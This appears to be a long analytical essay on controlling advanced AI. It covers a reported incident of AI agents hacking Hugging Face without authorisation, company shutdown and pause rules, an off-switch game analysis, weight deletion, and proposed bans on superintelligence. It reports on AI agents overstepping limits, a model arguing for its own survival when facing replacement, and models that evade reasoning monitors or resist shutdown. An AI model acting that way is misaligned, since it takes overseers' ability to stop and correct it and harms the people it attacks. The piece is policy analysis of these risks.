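OpenAI calls the break-in the first known case in which a group of AI agents carried out an attack without authorisation. One case is enough to prove that such an attack can happen, and this one supports the first three premises of the risk argument: the agents had capabilities that could undermine control, they used them against their developer's wishes, and they had the access to do harm. It does not support the fourth premise, that such a system may cause catastrophic and irreversible harm.

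One case also can't show how often agents will behave like this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In all four, the models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a mistake in the set-up had given them one. Four incidents is a tiny share, but Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents at the major AI companies.

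The rate evidently depends heavily on the conditions, and hacking tests with the safeguards off seem to be among the worst. This is somewhat reassuring for people who use AI models for ordinary work, but less so about stronger systems. Developers remove safeguards to find out what a new model can do, so the protection is weakest when they know the least about its abilities.

It is hard to say whether a stronger model would have behaved better or worse. It might have understood that the task was impossible and said so, especially with the training OpenAI has since added. It might also have been harder to catch. The July agents got in one another's way, misunderstood how OpenAI would score them and wrote down their plans in plain words. Software that monitors an agent's reasoning works only while the agent's real plans appear in that reasoning. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the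 agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances.

OpenAI described the attack as a "warning shot", and at least one proposed ban on superintelligence cites it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, agrees that it was a major warning and writes in Planned Obsolescence that, in her personal view, it might be the last one we get. People who favour continued development can answer that this warning worked. OpenAI caught a dangerous model before releasing anything like it, made a considerable sacrifice by delaying its own research, and told other developers what had gone wrong. This is a good answer as long as developers detect the next escape while they can still stop it. In July, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible only after Hugging Face had announced the hack.

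## Company rules for systems that cannot be controlled

OpenAI's managers shut down the models behind the July break-in by choice, not under a court order. Several AI companies have written rules for such situations in advance. Some rules cover how a model should behave when a person tries to stop it, while others cover when the company should stop building. A company can have very strict rules for its models and still make almost no commitments about its own conduct.

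### Microsoft's draft code

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) is a draft set of rules for the MAI family of models, which Microsoft develops itself. The company published it on 14 September and gave the public six weeks to comment. Its guiding idea is that people matter more than AI. Gibson (2026) reports in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* that Microsoft ranks predictable safety and control above all-purpose superintelligence and unchecked autonomy.

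*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) describes in detail the chain of command that the code sets up. The code comes first, then the policies of businesses that build products on the models, and then the wishes of users. A bank could forbid its customer service model to discuss investments, and a customer could not undo that. Neither the bank nor the customer could tell the model to resist being switched off.

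Under the draft, a model must never resist interruption, override, correction or shutdown by authorised people. When it works on its own, it needs an agreed stopping condition, and once it meets that condition it may not continue or restart without new permission. Any agent it hands work to must also comply with shutdown. Web pages, files and messages from other AI systems carry no authority by default, a rule that would have mattered in July, when OpenAI's agents took orders from one another.

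The draft also requires a model to fail its task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. Many of the tasks in OpenAI's test could not be completed by the permitted route, so an agent following this rule would have reported failure and stopped. The word "meaningfully" weakens the rule because the model has to judge which violations count, and a model that strongly prioritizes finishing may decide that the violation is trivial.

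Under this rule, a model that gives up a task to stay within the rules has failed the user but has done what Microsoft considers more important. This affects the purpose argument because Microsoft in effect makes correctability part of what the machine is for, so a model that resisted shutdown would be defective by its maker's own standard.

But Microsoft is not yet using the code to train its models. It plans to revise the code towards the end of 2026 and use that version to guide development from 2027. It calls the document a north star, not a guarantee of how its models perform today. The code also doesn't cover other companies' models that Microsoft hosts, so customers need to find out which model a feature uses to know whether the code applies.

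Even a finished code would only describe what Microsoft wants. OpenAI's agents had clear instructions in July and broke them, partly because their training had rewarded something else. Hennis sensibly advises buyers to treat the code as evidence, not as a control. The code does make some behaviour easier to test, since an outsider can check whether a model restarts after reaching its stopping condition or hides its actions from an auditor.

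Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) lists loss of control among the dangerous capabilities that the company looks for, and defines it as a model's ability to undermine control to the point where nobody can reliably direct, modify or shut it down. The framework's first version, from February 2025, committed Microsoft to pausing development and deployment if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently reduce. This duty falls on the company, so it would matter more than anything in the code if the model did not obey the code.

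### What Suleyman and Nadella have promised

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has gone further in interviews. He said Microsoft would not continue to develop a system with "the potential to run away from us", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). He thought this should be obvious to everyone, but called it a novel position in the industry.

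Taken literally, the pledge is very demanding. A system has the potential to run away long before it does so, and a strict reader might say that any capable agent with internet access already has that potential. *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Suleyman also called containment and alignment "red lines" for *releasing* superintelligent tools. A red line at release would come too late in some cases. The main model behind the July break-in did its damage during a test, and OpenAI never released it.

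He has also described superintelligence as an "anti-goal", even though he leads a superintelligence team, because he uses the word for two things. In Storyboard18's *Microsoft AI Chief warns Superintelligence may become too powerful* (2025), it means a system that improves itself, sets its own goals and acts independently of people. In Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, it means what he wants to build instead, a set of very capable systems that mostly stick to particular domains and work within limits. The designs differ, but a company under commercial pressure could widen a system's domain a little at a time without ever deciding to build the first kind.

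The pledge also required little of Microsoft when Suleyman made it, because his team did not yet have such a system to abandon. A month earlier, he had said in an interview for Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that the team would need a good year or two to produce frontier models, those among the most advanced anywhere. The promise will mean more if Microsoft ever keeps it by abandoning an expensive model that its customers want.

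Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has been more reluctant to abandon anything. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that he welcomed "deliberate pacing" when the code came out. In October, according to The Next Web, he argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or be compromised, and that an authorised person should always be able to stop it in the middle of a task. This rule only concerns interrupting a model at work, so Microsoft could follow it fully while building ever more powerful ones.

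### The value of an off switch

Microsoft wants its models to accept shutdown because the code requires it, whereas Russell's principles aim at a machine that accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, works out the logic of Russell's approach. A small example shows how it works and when it fails.

Suppose a machine that cares only about people's welfare is considering an action. There is a probability of 0.8 that the action is good, worth +10 to people, and a probability of 0.2 that it is bad, worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine simply acts, the expected value is

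0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 8 − 4 = 4.

Now suppose it proposes the action and lets a person stop it. If the person stops the action whenever it is bad and never otherwise, the expected value is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting because the person prevents an expected damage of 4. The machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone, even without a rule requiring it to.

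A machine that is certain the action is good has no reason to ask, because it expects 10 either way. It would be indifferent to disabling the switch, and would prefer to disable it if asking took any time. Its certainty may also be mistaken. If the action is really bad one time in five, a machine that goes ahead without asking gets people only 4 on average, instead of the 8 they would get if it asked.

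Human error weakens the reason too. Let *e* be the chance that the person makes the wrong decision, whether by stopping a good action or by allowing a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.2 × *e* × (−20) = 8 − 12*e*.

With an error rate of 10 per cent, the value is 6.8, still well above the value of 4 with no switch. At an error rate of one in three, it falls to 4 and the advantage is gone. It also falls to 4 if the person approves everything without looking.

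The two problems make each other worse. The more certain the machine is, the fewer mistakes people have to make before it rates acting alone as the better option.

| Machine's confidence that the action is good | Human error rate at which deferring stops being better |
|---|---|
| 80% | 33% |
| 95% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 0% |

Uncertainty alone is unlikely to keep advanced AI under control, because a more capable machine will often be less uncertain, and people will make more mistakes when they check work they barely understand.

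It also supports a fixed rule like Microsoft's. Suppose that the machine is 99 per cent confident but should be only 80 per cent confident, and that the person errs 10 per cent of the time. The machine calculates an expected value of 9.7 for acting and about 8.9 for deferring, so it acts. The true expected value for people is 4 if it acts and 6.8 if it defers. The developer can't tell from the machine's confidence whether that confidence is justified, so it has good reason to want a machine that accepts shutdown even when the machine's own calculation favours acting. The drawback is that people will sometimes stop a good action.

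The calculation assumes that the machine is trying to help people. OpenAI's agents in July were mostly trying to pass a test, and an off switch only gets in the way of an agent with that goal.

### When the other companies would stop

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework each set out the precautions that the company itself must take, depending on what its models can do. The companies revise these documents often, so the date of each version matters.

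| Rule | What could trigger a halt | Who decides | If rivals carry on | Has the company weakened it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches a "Critical" level before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Company leaders, with advice from an internal safety group; a board committee can overrule them | OpenAI may relax its requirements, on certain conditions | Partly |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Leaders believe both that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | The promise to delay does not apply unless Anthropic leads | Yes |
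| Google DeepMind, February and September 2025 | A model passes a warning threshold and the available safeguards look insufficient | Internal safety and compliance councils | Google may adopt fewer of the measures | The wording on halts, yes; the coverage has grown |

OpenAI's rule is the firmest of the three as written. It requires safeguards before release for systems that reach the "High" level, and during development as well for those that reach "Critical". At the Critical level, OpenAI must halt further development until it has worked out what those safeguards are. But the levels cover only biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI put the abilities closest to loss of control (long-range autonomy, self-replication and the undermining of safeguards) into a separate group of research categories, which do not trigger a halt. In the original 2023 version,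 OpenAI counted model autonomy among the main risks.

The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework added a clause allowing the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. The last condition is easy to meet if OpenAI believes that the rival's system has already raised that risk.

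Anthropic has retreated furthest. In 2023 it promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It later added an escape clause about reckless rivals, and in February 2026 it replaced the promise. It now commits to publishing regular risk reports and a plan for its safety work, and, as *Time* reported, to delaying development only in the circumstances listed in the table. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors went ahead, it would not help anyone.

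Kaplan's argument has some merit. A company that pauses alone loses its influence over how others build AI, and perhaps the income that pays for its safety research. A promise that the company would break under pressure is arguably worse than an honest account of what it will do, because other people may rely on the promise. Outsiders can also examine risk reports, as METR did. But the old promise was valuable because it didn't depend on what anyone else was doing. Under the new one, a developer in second place has no duty to delay, however dangerous its model is, and a developer can nearly always find some measure by which it is second.

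In 2024 Google DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or else take further precautions. By February 2025 it said only that its response *may* involve a pause, and that whether it adopted the measures might depend on whether other developers did the same. In September 2025, however, it extended its safety framework to models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. Google DeepMind covers loss of control more directly than OpenAI does, but has promised less about what it would do.

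In all three companies, a halt would damage the work and income of the people who decide whether to call one. By contrast, people who want to keep a tiger cannot license themselves. A California law has added a little outside control since January 2026 by requiring the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. But each developer writes its own framework and may change it if it publishes the change and the reasons within 30 days.

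### OpenAI's Critical level after July

Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if, given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish.

Outsiders can use this to check what OpenAI says about critical cyber capabilities, including its statement of August 2026. OpenAI accepts a duty to halt development of any model it calls Critical, and withholding the release would not be enough. If it denies that a model is Critical, it has to explain why the July agents did not meet the second test.

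There are arguments on both sides. The agents broke into Hugging Face though nobody had given them even the broad goal of attacking it. But they started from exposed login details, which suggests that the target was not very well defended. Hundreds of agents also pooled their discoveries, whereas the framework's test is what *a model* can do. The last point looks more like a gap in the rule than a defence, since anyone with enough computing power can run a model hundreds of times.

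OpenAI halted all work on the main model, which is roughly what the rule would require for a model at the Critical level. But it kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part. The safeguards on the public version cannot show that Sol is below Critical, because the levels measure what a model is able to do. The safeguards are relevant only to what OpenAI may do with the model once it knows the level.

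### What it takes to discard a model

A company that decides to get rid of a model can switch off public access in minutes, but it also has to find and delete every copy of the weights. There are copies on each group of servers that runs the model, in backups, and in snapshots that engineers saved during training, and the company may have given others to cloud providers or outside testers. If it encrypted every copy, it can destroy the keys instead, which leaves the files in place but makes them unreadable.

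Developers often make new models by training an old one further, or by training a different model on the old one's answers. Either method can pass on unwanted behavior, which is presumably why OpenAI's shutdown in July included models derived from the main one. Deleting a model also leaves its training data and code intact, so the company can make a similar one by paying for another training run.

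Withdrawing a model and keeping the file is simpler, but the company can then release the model again by accident. In March 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of launch because Twitter users had got it to post racist remarks. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during testing.

Company rules no longer work once a model's weights are public. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. That fits on a cheap disk and downloads in a little over two hours at a gigabit per second. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it could not remove those on private disks. A developer could build in an expiry date or a remote off switch, but whoever runs the model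 controls the computer and can remove either. Further training can also remove much of a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Large models need expensive hardware, which limits who can run them, but that limit weakens as hardware gets cheaper, and the file never wears out. A duty to discard a model with public weights has to take effect before the release, because afterwards the developer can only publish a better model and hope that people switch.

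### Anthropic's promise to keep its models

By contrast, Anthropic promised in November 2025 to preserve the weights of every model that it releases publicly or uses heavily inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retiring it and to record any preferences the model has, but it did not promise to act on them.

Anthropic's reasons were that some users are attached to particular models, researchers want to study old ones, and the models might have interests of their own. The company also cited safety. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 had argued for its own survival when it faced replacement, and had sometimes behaved badly when it had no legitimate way to prevent the replacement. If retirement does not mean deletion, a model may have less reason to resist it.

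Anthropic's commitment to keep model weights conflicts with a duty to delete a dangerous model, but not with a duty to withdraw one, since Anthropic can store the weights without running the model. The longer it stores them, the more opportunities there are to steal them. Anthropic announced no exception for dangerous models. It could add one, but a model that knew about the exception would have a reason to hide whatever made it dangerous.

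The safety reason also depends on the model's goals. If one of them is to continue existing, a promise to store the model may give it less reason to resist being switched off. The promise would make no difference to Russell's coffee robot, which resists being switched off only so that it can fetch the coffee, because it can't do that while it is stored on a disk.

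## Two proposed bans on superintelligence

A company can rewrite its own rules, as Anthropic did in February 2026, and its rules never bind its rivals. Some campaigners and politicians therefore want governments to ban superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban that could end once scientists and the public were satisfied. In September 2026 two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently. The bill also sets a much lower threshold than the statement does, and may forbid AI models that companies already sell.

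### A prohibition with two conditions

The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives the statement, which is one sentence long. The signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and ..." and strong public support for going ahead. A short preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks.

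The same institute had organised an open letter in March 2023 that asked developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That pause could have ended on schedule even if nobody had learned anything. The prohibition in the 2025 statement has no expiry date. One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. That is a fair description, although a ban with conditions for lifting it could also be temporary.

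More than 50,000 people had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, which lists five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and several religious leaders among them. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) names both Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, as signatories.

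Such a varied group can agree on a ban without agreeing on what is wrong with superintelligence. The institute's list of worries runs from unemployment and lost freedoms to human extinction. Proof that people can control the system might satisfy someone who signed because of extinction, but it would not satisfy someone who signed because of unemployment, since a perfectly controllable superintelligence could still do everybody's job. The second condition gives people with worries like this a say, because they could still refuse their support after the scientists were satisfied.

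In the institute's polling, 64 per cent supported its position and 5 per cent supported the status quo. This suggests that the public would accept a prohibition, but the second condition concerns public support for *ending* one. The statement doesn't specify whether meeting this condition would take a referendum, a legislative vote or a run of favourable polls.

### Who would decide that control is possible

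A more serious objection is that nobody has said how to establish a scientific consensus on control. Suppose 850 of 1,000 AI researchers say developers could build superintelligence safely, but most of the other 150 are the ones who study how AI systems escape control. It would be odd to call this a consensus. But if the rule requires near-unanimity, a few researchers who share Yampolskiy's view that control is impossible could keep the prohibition in place forever. Many leading experts also work for, and own shares in, the companies that want to build superintelligence.

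An international panel could take the place of a survey. Bengio and colleagues' report could serve as a model, but it makes no recommendations, and this panel would have to reach a verdict with a lot of money at stake.

The panel would also need evidence, but it could not test a superintelligence that nobody was allowed to build. It would have to reason from weaker systems, which works badly if the relevant abilities appear suddenly as systems grow. Anthropic lists such sudden jumps as a possibility in its risk report.

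The wording makes the condition even harder to meet, because scientists would have to agree that the development *will be* done safely, which partly requires predicting how companies will behave. In July, OpenAI had software that could have caught its agents but had not switched it on for the test. Scientists could have agreed that such software works without agreeing that OpenAI would use it.

The condition can still be useful, because lawmakers can set a standard first and leave the method for later. In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to show "substantial evidence" that their medicines work, and the Food and Drug Administration did not spell out in detail what counted as an adequate study until 1970. But unlike the statement, the 1962 law specified who would judge the evidence. A government turning the statement into law would have to decide who judges, and most of the political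 fight would probably be about that choice.

### Aguirre's limits on computation

A prohibition also needs a way to catch people who break it. In *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre, of the same institute, proposes regulating computation because it is much easier to find than an idea or a piece of code. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a city.

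Aguirre proposes caps of 10^27 operations for training a model and 10^20 operations per second for running it. An operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication. Governments would count the computation companies use, and could enforce the caps partly through security features built into the chips.

An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and in a large training run perhaps 40 per cent of that is useful work. A company with 100,000 of these chips would therefore get about 4 × 10^19 useful operations per second.

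| Operations used in training | What it corresponds to | Time on 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | The level at which the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill begins | 3 days |
| 2 × 10^25 | GPT-4, released in 2023 (outside estimate) | 6 days |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4, released in 2025 (outside estimate) | 5 months |
| 10^27 | Aguirre's cap | 9½ months |
| 4 × 10^27 | The largest run of late 2026, if earlier growth continued | 3 years |

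No known model had reached 10^27 operations when Aguirre proposed the cap in early 2025. The leading developers rarely publish the size of their training runs, so the last row is an extrapolation from Grok 4. It assumes that the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they had for more than a decade according to the research group Epoch AI. Growth may have been slower, since developers now also improve their models by other means. If the extrapolation is even roughly right, the largest current run is several times over the cap. Adopting Aguirre's proposal today would then probably require a decision about models that had already passed the limit, as well as stopping companies from going further.

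A fixed cap on computation weakens over time because developers find ways to get more from the same amount. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could get the same result with an eighth of the computation, so regulators would have to keep lowering the cap to keep abilities from rising.

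The limit on running a model is looser than it looks. Suppose a model uses 200 billion weights for each word fragment it produces, at about two operations per weight, and produces 100 fragments a second. Each copy then needs 4 × 10^13 operations per second. The 1,200 agents on the message board in July would together have needed about 5 × 10^16, roughly a two-thousandth of the cap, which would allow 2.5 million such agents at once. The cap would restrict a machine that works vastly faster than people, but it would not stop an ordinary swarm of agents from breaking into a company.

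Aguirre relies on liability to deal with harm from systems below the caps. A developer would be strictly liable for a system that combines high capability, generality and autonomy, and would have to pay for the harm it does even if the developer had been careful. Liability would also be joint and several, so a victim could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible, and the companies would then have to settle their shares among themselves. A system that lacked one of the three properties, such as a capable medical program with a single task, could qualify for ordinary liability instead.

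Strict liability might deter developers well before a court awarded damages, because insurers would have to price the risk and might refuse to cover the most dangerous systems. It is useless against extinction, since no one would be left to sue, which is presumably why Aguirre also wants the caps.

### What the Sanders-Casar bill forbids

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat from Texas, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Axios's *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. OpenAI released Astra the same day, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

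The sponsors introduced the bill (S. 5493 in the Senate) on 23 September. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill defines a system as superintelligent if it either beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The definition had been broader three weeks earlier. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary from the day of the announcement, included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so. Under that wording, almost any leading model would have been at risk of being banned.

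But the bill also bans any system with what it calls a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a characteristic that could lead to superintelligence. The bill lists six. Reason, a libertarian magazine, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five, all of them capacities of the system:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
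- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- helping people to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions.

The remaining ability is probably subverting shutdown commands. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, gave that as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would ban.

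The bill would immediately pause development of other advanced AI systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A company would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

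This resembles the licence for keeping a tiger, because the owner must satisfy an official beforehand. Requiring developers to submit plans before development is especially useful, because a regulator who looked only at finished products would have missed the main model behind the July break-in.

The pause would end when officials finished their work, whether or not anyone had shown that advanced AI was safe. A hurried department could end it by writing weak rules, and Congress could prolong it for years, without voting to extend it, by refusing to fund the staff.

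The department would also supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. A developer whose model resists shutdown would have a chance to repair it, which fits the principle that nobody should destroy a machine when a milder measure would work. However, a model that has lost an ability through training may regain it through more training, so the department would need to check that the repair lasts.

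Supervised destruction would work only on a system that has not escaped, so inspectors would have to find out what the system can do before then. The sponsors want the department to monitor systems at every stage, but inspectors would still have to get reliable results from a model that may detect when it is being tested.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare with the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. California is seeking far smaller penalties from OpenAI.

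Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Several employees of AI companies support it, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems, who said superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn’t be playing such games". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on the risks of superintelligence, praised the sponsors but declined to endorse the ban and asked for a more measured approach.

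### A chess program, a coding agent and a machine that resists shutdown

The bill does not cover a chess program that beats every human being, because the program does not exceed human performance in most domains, could not overthrow a government, and has none of the six characteristics. The result is less clear for Pluribus, a poker program that beat professional players in 2019, because it bluffs, and bluffing is a way of deceiving humans. No sensible prosecutor would bring a case over Pluribus, but a criminal law should not depend on prosecutors' good sense if a few more words would make its scope clear.

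A current coding agent is harder to classify, because the main definition, as Stan and Cappelletti report it, does not specify which humans the system has to beat. On a hypothetical list of 100 kinds of mental work, a leading model might do 70 better than an average adult but only 20 better than the best specialist. It would then count as a superintelligence if compared with the average adult, but fall well short if compared with specialists. In the Future of Life Institute's statement, "superintelligence" means a system that beats everyone at essentially everything, and the model would fall even further short of that standard.

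The coding agent fits the precursor list more easily. Writing and testing software is a large part of AI research, and the companies use their agents for this work. Many agents can also find and exploit security flaws.

The third machine is a weak program, far from superintelligent, that resists being switched off, such as Russell's coffee robot with its disabled switch. If the bill's list includes subverting shutdown, the bill bans this robot on the same terms as a system that could help to design a nuclear weapon. The robot would also be unacceptable under the purpose argument, since nobody can correct it while it runs, but its owner could keep it under the risk argument. A ban on resisting shutdown makes sense for a capable agent with internet access, but 20 years in prison seems an excessive penalty when the machine is a kitchen robot that anyone can pick up and unplug.

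The bill's main definition, by contrast, is based only on capability. A superintelligence that always obeyed would therefore be illegal, although Sanders has described the bill as a ban on systems "that humanity cannot fully control".

### Whether the bill outlaws present systems

In November, Del Schlangen argued in Reason that the bill would criminalise today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do. The argument is short.

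1. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one precursor characteristic.
2. The sponsors' own press release says that today's models can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, and can automate research to build smarter AI.
3. Both abilities are on the list.
4. So the bill outlaws models that the leading companies already have.

A defender could question the third step by reading "automate" narrowly. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) distinguishes the growing delegation of AI research to machines from full automation, in which no human intervenes, and says that people still set research priorities. If the bill means full automation, no present system qualifies, but present systems plainly do if partial automation is enough. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August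 2026 that AI systems completed 26 per cent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 per cent five months earlier.

The narrow reading doesn't help much, because the bill also bans systems that *greatly accelerate* AI research. Anthropic's own rules include a similar threshold, which is met when capabilities improve twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and the speed-up plausibly comes from AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from a METR investigation that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Anthropic says only that it may cross it imminently. Doubling the pace of research would count as a great acceleration in most fields.

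Reason's reading of the text therefore looks correct, and careful redrafting would not solve the sponsors' problem. Even if they replaced "greatly accelerate" with a precise measure such as Anthropic's, the ban might still cover the best current models. The sponsors have to decide whether they want to ban these models.

The sponsors could say that they do intend to ban some systems already on sale. Casar said in September that Congress should immediately ban AI systems too powerful to control, which may include some of these. But he also told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs. This addresses the worry that the bill would ban a chess program, but does little to reassure a hospital that uses a leading general-purpose model. Stan reports that the section-by-section summary presents self-modification as a warning sign, which suggests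 monitoring more than prohibition. If that is what the sponsors intend, the bill should require developers to report the ability and bring it under control, and should apply the ban only to those who fail to do so.

Schlangen's weaker complaint is that the bill punishes systems for what they could do, before they have done any harm. The law often treats dangerous things this way. A person who keeps explosives in a garage breaks the law before anything blows up, and it would be strange to wait for a system to disempower humanity before forbidding it. But such a law is fair only if people can tell whether they are breaking it. That is harder with a model than with explosives, because a developer often learns what a model can do only after training it.

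This matters more because the penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness usually means knowingly running a serious and unjustified risk. Since the sponsors say that existing models hack and automate research, every engineer who helps train a slightly better model could expect it to do the same. The ban on possession would also affect the weights of the July model, which OpenAI encrypted and kept. OpenAI would have to either destroy the weights or remove the model's ability to hack, and outside researchers would need an exemption to study such a model.

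In November, Casar proposed a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly builds better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. This bill would be easier to defend because it concerns the process most likely to advance faster than regulators can respond. It would still need to define recursive self-improvement, a term that the September bill uses once and never defines, according to Reason.

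### Permanent and conditional bans

A later Congress could repeal even a permanent ban on superintelligence, but evidence would have no legal effect until a majority of politicians acted on it. A conditional ban would end once the evidence was good enough and, if the law also required it, there was public support.

The purpose argument supports only a conditional ban. Its objection to a machine is that nobody can correct it, so the objection disappears once somebody shows that people can correct it. The same is true of the risk argument about loss of control. Both arguments therefore fit the Future of Life Institute's first condition much better than they fit the Sanders-Casar bill.

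Sanders and Casar nevertheless rely mostly on loss of control. In their announcement, they describe the July break-in at length, quote the agents' messages to one another, and complain that AI systems have been "stepping outside of their intended functions", which is a brief version of the purpose argument. These are good reasons to ban superintelligence until someone can control it, but they aren't reasons to continue the ban afterwards.

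A permanent ban needs a further reason, and there are at least three. One is that nobody will ever be able to control a superintelligence, as Yampolskiy believes, in which case a conditional ban would last for ever anyway. Another is that no panel could resist the pressure to declare the problem solved, so it is safer not to have one. The most convincing is that control would not be enough, because a superintelligence that perfectly obeyed its owner could make that owner a dictator.

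The bill addresses the danger of an obedient machine in the wrong hands better than the sponsors' rhetoric suggests. Their September summary covered systems able to disempower humanity "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government", with no exception for a system that does so on somebody's orders. Sanders also says that a handful of "Big Tech oligarchs" must not decide humanity's future. If the sponsors made this danger their main argument, they would have a reason for a permanent ban that would hold however well AI could be controlled. A supporter of conditional bans could reply that the public can refuse to consent to lifting the ban for the same reason, but polls are a weak defence against people who expect to gain that much power.

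The two kinds of ban also give companies different incentives. A company that might one day get permission to build superintelligence has a reason to pay for research on control, but also to pay for experts who will say that the research has succeeded. A permanent ban removes both incentives, but it would deny people whatever benefits superintelligence offers even if it could be built safely.

On the evidence so far, a conditional ban with a named, independent judge fits the argument about control better than a permanent ban does. A weakness of both bans is that they bind only those a government can reach. The statement doesn't specify which governments would enforce its proposed prohibition, and the bill would direct the United States to seek agreements with other countries.

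### Other legal routes

British campaigners have concentrated on regulation. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. In March 2025, Lord Holmes of Richmond reintroduced his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill in the House of Lords. The bill would create an authority to oversee AI but would not ban superintelligence.

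Other campaigners have turned to existing law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. *Claims Journal* reported that the plaintiffs want to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite the company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

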